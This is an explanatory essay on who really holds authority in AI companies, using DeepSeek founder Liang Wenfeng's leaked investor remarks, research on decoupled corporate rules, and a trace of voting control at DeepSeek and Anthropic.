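# How formal and informal authority shape decisions inside AI companies

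## Formal authority, informal authority and the claim to be constrained

Corporate governance is the set of rules and habits that determine who makes a company's decisions and who can overrule them. The governance of AI companies has drawn unusual attention, partly because a handful of executives control systems that affect many people who have no vote in the matter, and partly because several of those executives say they do not really decide alone. Some cite a trust or nonprofit board with legal power over them, while others cite informal constraints, such as a shared mission, agreement among the staff, or a custom of letting researchers work without interference. These claims may describe real limits on the executives, or they may be a flattering description of a company whose boss can do as he likes.

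In July 2026 a transcript full of such statements spread across Chinese social media. It records nearly four hours of talk, apparently by Liang Wenfeng, the founder and chief executive of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company known for strong AI models that anyone can download. One long Chinese version, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* ("Full record of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour exchange with investors"), contains three claims about how DeepSeek runs.

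Liang says that a vision organises the company. *Despite China's 996 culture* (Royle, 2026) quotes him in English as saying, "We don't really have an organization." Nobody has ever written the vision down, and he grants that colleagues may each understand it a little differently, though they agree on the broad direction.

He also says he cannot push an initiative through without consensus. Before starting something, he looks at whether people want to do it. He may lean one way and try to steer, but he calls the effect very limited. He says his authority inside the company rests on consensus too.

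The last claim is that nobody has KPIs (key performance indicators, the numerical targets that companies commonly use to judge staff). Liang describes two tracks of work. On the bottom-up track, people pursue whatever interests them, and no one manages them. On the top-down track, which he calls "proper work", the company needs everyone to work together, as when it releases a new model, and each person gets a part to do. He would like proper work to take up no more than half of anyone's time.

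### Where the transcript came from

Royle reports in *Fortune* that Tencent Technology, the technology news desk of Tencent, obtained and transcribed the session. Tencent was also the largest outside investor in DeepSeek's financing that summer. Royle calls the session a discussion with staff, but the Chinese technology site 36Kr described it as a meeting with investors.

36Kr is almost certainly right. In the Chinese text, Liang opens by welcoming "all the investors", and the host later begs them not to pass on sensitive numbers. Two reports published on 18 June, before the leak, also support this. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang had addressed investors online the previous month, and *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026) referred to a "four-hour meeting". OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang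 Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates the conversation to 20 May.

The credibility of such a claim depends partly on its audience. When a chief executive tells his staff that he can do nothing without them, they can compare this with their own experience at work. Investors have much less to compare it with, and these investors were deciding whether to put money into a company that its founder would continue to lead.

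Feng (2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, notes that DeepSeek did not confirm the document's authenticity, and Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, say that Bloomberg had not verified it either. But Fan and Li also report, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. That reaction would be odd if the document were pure invention. (The company later raised more money, with Griessel (2026), in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, putting its latest round at $15 billion.) So it seems reasonable to treat the transcript as a fair guide to what Liang said, but not to rely on its exact wording, because the Chinese text has gaps and garbled sentences, and other versions went through other editors.

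The English version on 36Kr also gives some sums ten times too large, an easy mistake because Chinese counts large numbers in units of a hundred million. The financing Liang was discussing came to about 50 billion yuan, or $7.4 billion in the bilingual text from Sinocism (2026), and Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan of it himself.

### Who decides in law

OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, as are most large US corporations. Under Delaware law, shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting (Justia, *2024 Delaware Code*, 2024), and each share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The board manages the business or directs those who do. It usually appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, though the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter lets a company's bylaws prescribe another way of choosing officers. Executives run the company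 from day to day.

Shareholders own a company but don't run it, as Open Casebook, a free collection of legal teaching texts, emphasizes. Most of the power in a company's chain of authority is the power to decide who holds the next job down. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason, and some major transactions need shareholders' consent as well as the board's, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. But a shareholder who dislikes a product launch has no right to cancel it.

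Chinese law, which governs DeepSeek, is broadly similar. Article 4 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) entitles shareholders to take part in important decisions and in selecting managers, and Article 5 makes a company's articles of association binding on shareholders, directors and senior executives.

The chain of formal authority works as a check only if different people hold the positions in it. If one person has most of the votes, he picks the directors who are supposed to supervise him, and no one above him can dismiss him. All formal authority then depends on who holds the votes, and companies have several ways to separate voting power from financial ownership.

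The most common device is to issue more than one class of shares, each with its own voting and economic rights. A Delaware charter can let one class elect its own directors and give those directors more votes than other directors. Both founders and investors use this device. Fan and Nguyen (2025) report in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture capital firms typically take preferred shares together with board seats, through which they can influence budgets and the hiring and firing of senior managers.

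A limited partnership separates money from control more sharply, because a general partner manages it while the limited partners contribute capital and have little say. DeepSeek raised its June 2026 funding round through such a partnership, with its chief executive as manager, according to the research firm Sacra.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose written into the charter and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's for-profit arm. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director meets the balancing duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders, not the intended beneficiaries, can sue to enforce the duty, and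 they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware court also declined to review the sale of a public benefit corporation under the usual standard, which asks whether directors sought the best price for shareholders. The form therefore protects directors who want to put the mission ahead of profit but does little to compel other directors to do so.

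### Formal, real and informal authority

The law determines who may make a decision, but not who makes it in practice. Distinguishing the two requires a few terms, which a small restaurant can illustrate.

Formal authority is the legal or contractual right to make a decision, or to overrule whoever made it. A restaurant's owner has formal authority over the menu because she has the right to remove any dish, even if she has never done so.

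Real authority is effective control over decisions, whoever holds the formal right to make them. If a restaurant owner cannot cook and has approved every menu her chef has proposed for ten years, the chef has real authority over the menu. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew this distinction between formal and real authority in 1997. Formal rights can still matter, since an owner who reads each menu closely and sends half of them back has both kinds of authority.

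Informal authority is real authority held without a legal right to it. It comes from knowledge, reputation, relationships or control of resources. The chef's control over the menu is informal, and so is the authority of the old waiter who settles every quarrel about shifts because the others trust him.

A constraint is an arrangement that stops executives from doing something they want to do, or leaves them worse off if they do it. A restaurant owner is constrained if the bank will not pay cheques above a certain sum without a business partner's signature. The owner is also constrained, though not legally, if serving frozen chips would make the chef quit and the customers follow him.

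A legitimating narrative is an account of how a company is run that makes its leaders' power acceptable without limiting it. For example, an owner who draws up the shifts alone might tell her staff, "We're a family here." Even if she means it, this is a legitimating narrative if it doesn't change what she can do.

OpenAI is the best-known case in which formal and real authority differed. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it clearly had the right to do, but he had the job back within five days.

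### Why people go along

Liang's remarks don't sound like a claim to power, which is one reason to read them alongside Max Weber. The German sociologist argued in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922, that rulers are seldom content with obedience based only on habit, fear or advantage. They also try to cultivate a belief in their right to rule. Weber sorted the grounds for that belief into tradition, legal procedure, and charisma, meaning the exceptional qualities that followers see in a leader.

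As a celebrated founder, Liang seems to have charisma to draw on, but he plays it down. In the transcript he calls himself and his colleagues a group of very ordinary people and says his authority comes from their agreement. Weber described leaders whose personal authority is hidden behind a legitimacy that formally comes from the will of the governed. Liang's own account is not enough to establish whether he is such a leader. The account may also come to constrain him, provided that people can see when he departs from it and can do something about it, because a leader who has told everyone that he acts only by consensus risks losing some of their belief in him if they catch him ignoring it.

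In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Herbert Simon, the American political scientist and economist, defined an employee's "area of acceptance" as the range of orders she will follow without weighing their merits herself. When an order falls outside that range, employees argue, stall or leave. The width of the range depends on what the organisation offers and what it can threaten, so a specialist whom every rival wants to hire may have quite a narrow one.

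This gives staff a possible hold over executives that appears in no charter. Liang comes close to saying so when he names the team's stability as DeepSeek's one essential interest and its loss as the greatest risk. He adds that the recent financing has reduced the risk considerably, because employees now hold valuable stock options. Liu's article describes a ban on poaching staff as the "hardest red line" in the deal. If departures give researchers their influence, measures that make departures less likely may weaken this constraint on executives, even while everyone is happier.

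Simon's idea also explains why it is hard for outsiders to tell how far a chief executive's authority extends when they see no conflict in the company. Staff may be following orders because they would accept almost anything, or the chief executive may know exactly which orders they would refuse and avoid giving any that come close.

### What would the executives have done otherwise?

We can separate these cases by asking what the executives would have done without the arrangement. If they would have done the same thing, the arrangement did not constrain them in that decision, even if everyone sincerely believes in it.

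Liang says DeepSeek first set a high price for one of its models because it feared more demand than it could serve, and the team was not pleased. When he later cut the price to a quarter of that, people cheered in the company chat. Their displeasure may have forced the cut, or he may have been ready to make it anyway once the company could serve the demand, and the staff merely liked the result. The anecdote fits both explanations. Choosing between them would require knowing what he wanted to charge and what he would have done if the team had not minded.

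Liang says that DeepSeek could earn more by raising its prices, but that it holds back because restraint improves its chances of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. He calls this restraint a strategy. The strategy may be admirable, but an executive who follows his own strategy is doing what he wants and can change it when his aims change.

No one could ask this about every decision in a company, and most decisions hardly matter. Five kinds probably matter most in an AI company, because they are hard to undo or because they shape many later choices.

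The allocation of computing power determines which research can happen. In an earlier account carried by Fortune (2025), Liang said that anyone at DeepSeek with a good idea could use the training clusters at any time, but that management allocated resources from the top down once the idea showed promise. ChinaTalk's newsletter analysis *The DeepSeek Thesis* finds a similar limit in the 2026 remarks, which say that researchers choose their own projects for half their time, but only if computing power is available.

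Releasing a model is difficult to reverse, and close to impossible to reverse if the company lets anyone copy the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Raising money can bring in new votes and conditions. According to the Chinese article that Sinocism translated, DeepSeek's first outside round broke with Liang's earlier principle of no fundraising. The power to hire and fire, including the power to fire the chief executive, determines who takes part in every later discussion, even those that end in consensus.

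The fifth is a change to a safety policy, the conditions a company sets itself for training or releasing potentially dangerous models. A company that wrote its own policy can often rewrite it, so it matters a lot who has to agree. Liang's remarks don't help here. ChinaTalk's writers noticed that the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours of conversation.

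## What evidence separates a real constraint from a legitimating story

Outsiders cannot rerun a company's decision without the constraint to see what the executives would have done. They have to rely on evidence such as interviews, charters, resignations and abandoned products, and a determined reader can fit most of it to either a real constraint or a legitimating story. An observation helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other.

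Evidence can't separate a real constraint from a legitimating story if both would produce it. Buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares from investors, tend to coincide with chief executives' share-based pay, and critics have suspected executives of timing them for their own benefit. *Equity Based Compensation and the Timing of Share Repurchases* (2025) attributes the overlap to the corporate calendar. Companies usually restrict trading until shortly after they announce their earnings, so buybacks and share awards would coincide whether executives were honest or self-serving. After accounting for the calendar, the paper finds no such link, and it finds that companies were less likely to buy back shares when the chief executive was selling.

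### How far an observation should move the odds

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors a real constraint over a legitimating story. It is the probability of the observation if the constraint is real, divided by its probability if the constraint is only a story. Multiplying the earlier odds that the constraint is real by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a founder says he cannot act without consensus among his staff, and we start at even odds that this is true. All the numbers below are invented.

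| Observation | Probability if consensus binds him | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | New odds that it binds him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He praises consensus | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Staff block something he is known to want, for good | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| A thorough search finds no such case | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.72 to 1 |
| Staff approve all his proposals within minutes | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 1 to 3 |

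A founder's praise for consensus is not evidence that it binds him. He would probably praise it even if it didn't, because doing so makes him sound modest.

Seeing the founder's wish blocked moves the odds that the constraint is real to 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. We would expect to see this only 30% of the time in a company where the constraint is real, but it would be much rarer in one where the constraint is just a legitimating story. It could still happen there, for instance if the founder lost interest in his idea and let the staff take credit for blocking it.

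If a search finds no case where consensus stopped a leader from doing what he wanted, the probability that consensus binds him falls only to about 42%. Quick approval of everything lowers that probability more, because although it can happen under real consensus, it is more likely when staff sign whatever they are given.

These results depend heavily on the 3% chance that an unconstrained founder's wish gets blocked. If that chance were 10%, the ratio would drop from 10 to 3. Nobody has measured such probabilities for AI companies, so the 91% is not a reliable figure. The exercise is useful mainly because it makes people say how likely their evidence would be if they were wrong. It also shows that strong evidence can bring people's views closer. Someone who began at 4 to 1 against the founder's claim would end up at 2.5 to 1 in favour after the same blocked wish.

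Weak observations can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would move even odds to 8 to 1. Three employees repeating what the founder told them at one meeting count as one observation.

### Tests that a claim must pass, and tests that nearly settle it

Social scientists who study single cases face the same problem and have developed a method for it, process tracing, which uses evidence from within a case to decide between explanations of its outcome. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests for such evidence, and Bennett and Checkel describe the properties of each in *Process Tracing*.

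Failing a "hoop" test rules a claim out, but passing does little to confirm it. For example, if consensus governs a company's big decisions, staff must at least hear about them beforehand. If the company's researchers learned about a funding round from the news, consensus did not govern that round. But early notice is only weak evidence of consensus, because many executives announce their plans early and then ignore the reaction.

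"Smoking gun" evidence, by contrast, nearly settles the matter if found, but its absence does little to weaken the case for a real constraint. An example would be a message in which a founder drops a launch he badly wanted because the team refuses to work on it. Even if the constraint is real, people at the company might never write such a message, let alone publish it. The blocked wish in the table is this kind of evidence.

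A "straw in the wind" is evidence that slightly favors one explanation, such as one employee writing warmly about how decisions get made. A "doubly decisive" test would confirm one explanation and eliminate the other, but BetterEvaluation, which publishes guidance on evaluation methods, warns that such evidence is rarely available.

Even the strongest of these tests is not conclusive, because records may be incomplete and there may be an explanation no one has considered. It usually makes sense to start with the hoop tests, which are often quick. Checking a charter for a supposed veto may take an afternoon, and if the veto doesn't exist, there is no need to ask whether anyone would dare to use it.

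### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

Executives' statements about the limits on their own authority are the weakest evidence, for the reason given in the table's first row. They are stronger evidence when they are specific enough to be proven wrong. For example, Liang's story that his team disliked a particular price is slightly stronger evidence than his general remark that his authority rests on consensus.

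Written rules are better, because other people can check what they say and who may change them. But a rule establishes only formal authority.

Conduct that requires the company to give something up is harder to fake. An executive who turns down revenue for a principle probably believes in it, but the sacrifice alone doesn't show whether he is bound by it. Bachrach and Baratz's *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) illustrates the difficulty with an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. The man may halt because of the gun, or perhaps because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have halted for an unarmed one too.

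A company's willingness to take a loss is good evidence of what its executives prefer, but showing that something binds them also requires a sign that they would rather have done otherwise. Liang's low prices cost DeepSeek money, but he describes them as his own strategy, so they may reflect his preference rather than a constraint. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models raises the same question of whether executives were constrained or did what they preferred.

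Bachrach and Baratz argue that one person has power over another only if the two are in conflict and the second gives way for fear of a penalty. The second must also know what the first wants, mind the penalty more than giving way, and believe the threat is serious. A board's right to dismiss a chief executive can fail to meet several of these conditions. A founder who would happily start a rival company may not mind losing his job much, and one who is sure the directors would never dare dismiss him has no reason to worry about it.

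An executive who was overruled is better evidence of a real constraint than one who held himself back, because the conflict is in the open and he lost. Bachrach and Baratz argue that researchers can infer what someone wanted from his behaviour, as courts do with intent. A budget request or an email from before the decision is much better evidence than a later recollection, because an executive who lost may say that he never cared, and one who wants to appear constrained may exaggerate a defeat.

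The issue must also be important, since a founder can lose an argument about office furniture without giving up much. The defeat also has to last, and Sam Altman's at OpenAI did not. Even a lasting defeat shows a constraint only on decisions of that kind. Bachrach and Baratz point out that a traffic policeman may have power over people as motorists and none otherwise. Similarly, staff who can stop a product launch may have no say over a funding round.

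A board that fires its chief executive shows that it can punish him, but also that fear of the board was not holding him back. That fear may still hold back his successor. Bachrach and Baratz call the use of a sanction an admission of defeat, because it means that the threat didn't work. Their example is President Truman, who dismissed General MacArthur in 1951 after failing to get him to comply with the administration's policy on Korea.

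The strongest evidence usually comes from executives' attempts to remove a constraint. Changing a charter or dissolving a committee takes money and goodwill, and few people would use much of either to escape a rule they never expected to stop them. If they try hard and fail, the constraint has held against people who wanted it gone, and even if they succeed, it probably mattered until then, though it no longer does. Executives sometimes have other reasons to remove a rule, such as legal tidiness or investor pressure, so it helps to look at what they did afterward.

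### Rules that companies adopt and don't use

Sociologists and management researchers have studied how much we should trust a written rule when we know nothing about its use. They call it decoupling when an organization publicly adopts a policy or structure without changing its practice.

The idea comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977), who argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them to. Doing so brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not it improves the work. Since these structures often conflict with the work's practical demands, organisations keep them separate from the work itself. They make their goals vague, delegate to professionals whom managers don't watch closely, and turn inspection into a formality. Meyer and Rowan observed that hospitals tried to ignore cure rates and that schools played down measures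 of achievement.

A legitimating story can persist without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan describe a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which insiders and outsiders assume that an organization's structure works and tactfully overlook signs that it doesn't. An employee's sincere belief in her company's safeguards is therefore weak evidence that they work.

Meyer and Rowan's argument was mainly theoretical. James Westphal and Edward Zajac later measured decoupling in large American companies, beginning with long-term incentive plans, which reward executives for meeting performance goals over several years. These plans are supposed to align a chief executive's interests with the shareholders'. But a company can announce a plan and then never grant awards under it, which leaves the chief executive's pay largely unchanged.

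Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, studied 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades. They found that adopting a plan without using it was especially common where the chief executive was powerful or the company had been performing poorly. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans, while later ones more often seemed to want the legitimacy. If this holds more generally, adopting a check on executives is weaker evidence of a real constraint once the check has become fashionable.

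Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, then asked how the stock market responded. The 408 companies they studied adopted 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991 but made no grants under 102 of them (52%). Delay does not explain the missing grants, because every company that made grants announced them at the same time as the plan.

Investors rewarded companies even when they didn't use their plans. Over a two-day window around the announcement, companies with unused plans earned returns 2.13 percentage points higher than expected, compared with 1.85 points for companies that used theirs, and the gains were still there about a year later. How a company explained its plan mattered more than whether it used it. Companies with unused plans gained 2.83 points if they explained the plan as serving shareholders' interests, and 1.37 points if they didn't. Even with money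 at stake, investors were poor judges of whether a constraint was real, so their approval of an AI company's governance is probably weak evidence that the governance constrains anyone.

The unused plans also seem to have made other reforms less likely. Westphal and Zajac estimate that a company that had adopted an unused plan in the previous three years had less than half the usual odds of separating the roles of chief executive and board chair. It was also less likely to increase the proportion of outside directors. A constraint that is adopted but never used can therefore be worse than none if it satisfies the people who would otherwise have pressed for a real one.

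Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, found a similar gap in share buybacks. The 412 companies they studied adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990. A plan usually gives the number of shares the company intends to buy but no exact dates. On average, companies left between 57% and 61% of those shares unbought, depending on which group of plans one averages.

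Companies carried out less of their announced share buybacks when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac measured this power by how long he had served compared with the directors, how many of them had joined after him, whether he also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. The effect was modest. About one standard deviation more power went with buying roughly 0.4 percentage points less of the available shares each year, when the average was 9%. The effect was larger at companies whose directors also sat on the boards of companies that had not carried out their buybacks, which suggests that executives learn from their contacts how little an announcement commits them to.

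An uncompleted share buyback is weaker evidence of decoupling than an unused incentive plan. A company may have a good reason to stop buying, such as a rise in the share price. Westphal and Zajac controlled for several financial factors, but they can't have captured them all.

*All The Rage* (Van Bekkum and Zhang, 2014) found a similar pattern in guidelines that require executives to own a certain amount of their company's stock. By 2010, about two-thirds of the companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, had such guidelines, but they applied them very loosely, and managers did not own more stock as a result.

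A company can also carry out one policy faithfully while another cancels its effect. *Competitive Pay Policies in CEO Compensation* (Ferrari, Jain and colleagues, 2024) examines companies that pay chief executives in shares, supposedly to tie their wealth to results, but set the value of the award to match what other companies pay. When the share price falls, the same sum buys more shares, so a chief executive who does badly receives more of them.

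None of this research was about AI companies, and incentive plans differ from safety policies and trusts, but the findings give us a rough starting estimate. If we know only that a company has announced a check on its executives, a 50% chance that it will ever use the check seems a reasonable guess, and the chance is perhaps lower where the chief executive dominates the board.

### What silence can mean

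Decoupling can be detected, because someone can check whether a company actually made its grants. A company in which executives and their supposed overseers never disagree is harder to interpret. One reason is that people often hold back proposals they expect others to block, so no conflict becomes visible. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the "rule of anticipated reactions".

Bachrach and Baratz illustrate this with a president who sends Congress only the bills that most lawmakers will like. All his bills pass, but that doesn't show he has power over Congress. Likewise, a founder whose staff have never rejected a proposal may just be good at guessing what they would refuse.

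An oversight board that has never objected to anything is just as ambiguous. It may be powerless, or executives may avoid proposing anything it would veto. Both explanations make a lack of objections likely, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and it is a mistake to infer either consent or weakness.

Liang says he looks at whether people want to do something before he starts it, so his claim about consensus is partly a claim about anticipated reactions. If that is true, researchers may find few overruled proposals at DeepSeek. The claim can still be tested, but the evidence has to come from records or remnants of ideas he dropped early, such as a draft budget or an abandoned prototype.

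What a company does after a constraint changes is also evidence of whether the constraint was real. Suppose a company launches a surveillance product a month after the last sceptic leaves its board. Her expected objection would then be a good explanation of why the company hadn't launched it earlier, particularly if nothing else had changed.

Executives can also misjudge what others want or will do. Bachrach and Baratz add in a footnote that a person may give in to what he thinks others want, then learn that he misread them or that they never meant to punish him. A chief executive who shelves a project for fear of a staff revolt is constrained for the time being, even if the staff would not have minded, but the constraint can disappear as soon as he tests it.

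Staff also anticipate reactions. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) describes a professor who goes to a meeting ready to raise an issue but keeps quiet because he realizes that speaking up would get little support and might harm him. The minutes would show no disagreement.

Powerful people can get their way without winning arguments if awkward questions regularly go unraised. Bachrach and Baratz called confining decisions to "safe" issues "nondecision-making". It can work through procedures, shared values and myths about how the organisation runs. An AI company's researchers might argue freely about which experiments to run, and genuinely agree, while no one feels able to ask whether the company should sell to the military. They would have real authority over experiments, but we could not infer anything about military sales from their consensus.

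Bachrach and Baratz criticised studies such as Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), which examined who got their way over redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven. They thought this approach missed the power to keep other matters from being decided at all. Studying AI companies only through their public fights has a similar flaw. A fight often means that someone misjudged what the other side would accept, so this method misses both the constraints that work without open conflict and the subjects that nobody dares to raise. A safer approach is to choose the decisions first, such as a company's largest allocations of computing power or changes to its safety policy, and then find out whether anyone objected.

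The search for suppressed issues can go too far, because a suspicious person can imagine them anywhere. Geoffrey Debnam complained in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that Bachrach and Baratz's approach doesn't help with empirical research. He also argued that they didn't distinguish issues that someone covertly keeps off the agenda from issues that get no hearing because of a more general bias. Both complaints seem fair. To keep the idea testable, it is probably best to count an issue as suppressed only if there is some trace of it, such as a question that managers removed from a staff meeting or an objection that an employee drafted but didn't send.

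### Witnesses who own shares

The people who know about unsent objections are mostly insiders, and in AI companies many of them hold shares or options. If customers and investors like the idea that a company's leaders are principled and restrained, an employee who vouches for those leaders helps support the value of her own shares or options. She may be entirely honest, but she would have a reason to say the same thing if it were false. Colleagues with the same kind of stake share that incentive, so agreement among several hundred of them is weaker evidence than agreement among as many people with no stake.

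Former employees aren't necessarily more reliable. Some still own shares, while others have joined a competitor or left after a quarrel. It helps to ask what each witness stands to gain from being believed, and to give more weight to statements against that interest, as when an employee with valuable options says the company's safety committee has never been allowed to see a model before its release.

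A detailed account is also easier to check than a general claim such as "we decide everything together". If an employee says that the founder wanted to release a model in March, that the security team refused, and that he gave up after a meeting on the 12th, other people who were at the meeting can say whether that happened.

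## Tracing who holds the votes

Votes are the easiest part of a company's authority to check without relying on witnesses, because companies have to file much of the evidence with a public office. The work goes in this order:

1. Get the charter and the list of shareholders. A company that sells shares to the US public describes both in a prospectus, which it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. Delaware supplies copies of private companies' charters, and China runs a national register of companies and their shareholders.
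2. List the classes of share, with the votes and the claim on profits that each one carries.
3. Whenever a shareholder is a company, partnership or trust, find out who directs its vote, and carry on until only people are left.
4. Note what proportion of the votes it takes to elect directors and to change the charter.
5. Find the smallest group of people who can reach each threshold.
6. Ask who could remove those people from the positions that give them their votes.

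Most mistakes in tracing votes involve holding companies and partnerships, because these separate a person's economic stake from the votes he controls. An economic stake is a claim on the company's profits, and on the proceeds if the company is sold. Multiplying the percentages along the chain of ownership gives the economic stake but not the share of votes, because whoever manages a partnership usually casts all of its votes. Suppose a founder owns 1% of a partnership that owns 20% of a company. His economic stake through the partnership is 0.2%, but if he manages the partnership, he controls 20% of the company's votes.

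### DeepSeek: one man and several partnerships

In April 2026 DeepSeek raised its registered capital, the sum that shareholders have committed to pay in, from 10 million to 15 million yuan. According to Digitimes' *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake*, Liang Wenfeng's commitment rose from 100,000 yuan to 5.1 million. That accounts for the whole increase, and it raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%.

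The number 34 matters because Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's articles of association or registered capital, or to merge or dissolve it. Anyone with more than a third of the votes can therefore block these decisions. Most other shareholder decisions need only more than half. Shareholders in a company of DeepSeek's type vote in proportion to their capital unless its articles provide otherwise, so a thorough check would include the articles.

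A veto is much weaker than control. With 34% of the votes and no allies, Liang could have blocked a merger but could not have elected any directors.

He almost certainly had more than that. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) gives an estimate of about 67.42% for his direct and indirect stake after the funding round that DeepSeek registered in November (*DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*, 2026). If his direct holding is still 5.1 million yuan, it is now 25.6% of the registered capital, because the company has issued more since April. He must then hold the other 42 points or so through other entities. Liang put about 20 billion yuan into the June round, but at the reported valuation of more than $50 billion this would have bought him less than 6%. So he probably held a large indirect stake before April as well, and his direct stake of 1% was a very poor measure of his control.

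The June round gave most outside investors no votes. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) relays a report by The Information that investors had to put their money into a limited partnership managed by Liang and could not sell for five years. The one exception was reportedly China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund that invested in DeepSeek directly and kept its voting rights. The Information's report is the only source for the state fund's special terms, and Reuters could not verify it.

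The November round followed the same pattern, and the evidence for it is better because IT之家 took it from the national register. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from about 16.4 million to 19.9 million yuan, and the one new shareholder was a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan. If the partnership took all of the new capital, it owns 17.4% of DeepSeek. The partnership has 31 outside partners, and Liang owns 99% of the company that is its managing partner.

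Tencent contributed 9.57% of the partnership's capital, as did three funds linked to the battery maker CATL. The partnership holds 17.4% of DeepSeek, so Tencent's economic stake through it is about 1.7%. The managing partner casts the votes that go with that stake.

Liang's own votes are harder to determine, because IT之家 does not explain how it calculated the 67.42%. If that is his economic stake, he also directs the outside partners' 17.4%, which gives him about 85% of the votes before counting the partnership from June. If it already includes the partnerships' shares, he controls about 67%. Either figure is above two-thirds, so he can change the articles of association without anyone else's vote. At the lower figure, however, selling new shares equal to just over 1% of the existing capital to someone outside his control would take him below two-thirds, though he would keep a comfortable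 majority.

The smallest winning group at DeepSeek is therefore one person, Liang. No combination of other shareholders can outvote him on who sits on the board. They might be able to remove him as manager of the partnerships, but that depends on the partnership agreements, which are private.

### Anthropic: two bodies with different votes

Votes at Anthropic take longer to trace because the founders control one kind and a trust controls another. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its initial public offering (IPO, its first sale of shares to the public), describes five classes of common stock.

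| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, on a single share | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
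| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The general vote covers whatever shareholders as a whole decide, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The Class F share always carries 50.1% of this vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that issuing more Class A shares does not dilute that figure, and that adding it to the trust's power would be a mistake because the two are not percentages of the same vote.

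The IPO closed on 20 November. Anthropic (2026) reported that investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares for about $93.5 billion, while seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought Class N shares for another $26 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus as showing that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Both are among the largest outside owners, but they hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. If either sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain votes, but the buyer would only join the holders who share the other 49.9% of the votes.

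The founders' company, Founder LLC, has seven members: Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, and Dario and Daniela Amodei. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can decide how to cast the Class F vote. Benjamin Mann, also often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no say in the vote.

According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares if most of the founders cannot agree, and it lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the company for 90 days. Until then, the founders can sell or give away nearly all of their other stock without losing control. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away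 80% of their equity, which would leave the founders with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the general vote.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, reports that the trust would still choose most of the directors after the Class F share lapses, and that the board would divide into three groups with three-year terms. Ordinary shareholders would therefore not gain control of the board, and they might have to wait several years to replace all the directors the trust doesn't choose.

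### Who can remove whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's board has seven seats. Zinner reports that the general vote fills three and the trust fills four, although one of the trust's choices needs further approval. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and appoint new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. If they also choose directors by majority vote, three trustees are enough to pick most of Anthropic's board.

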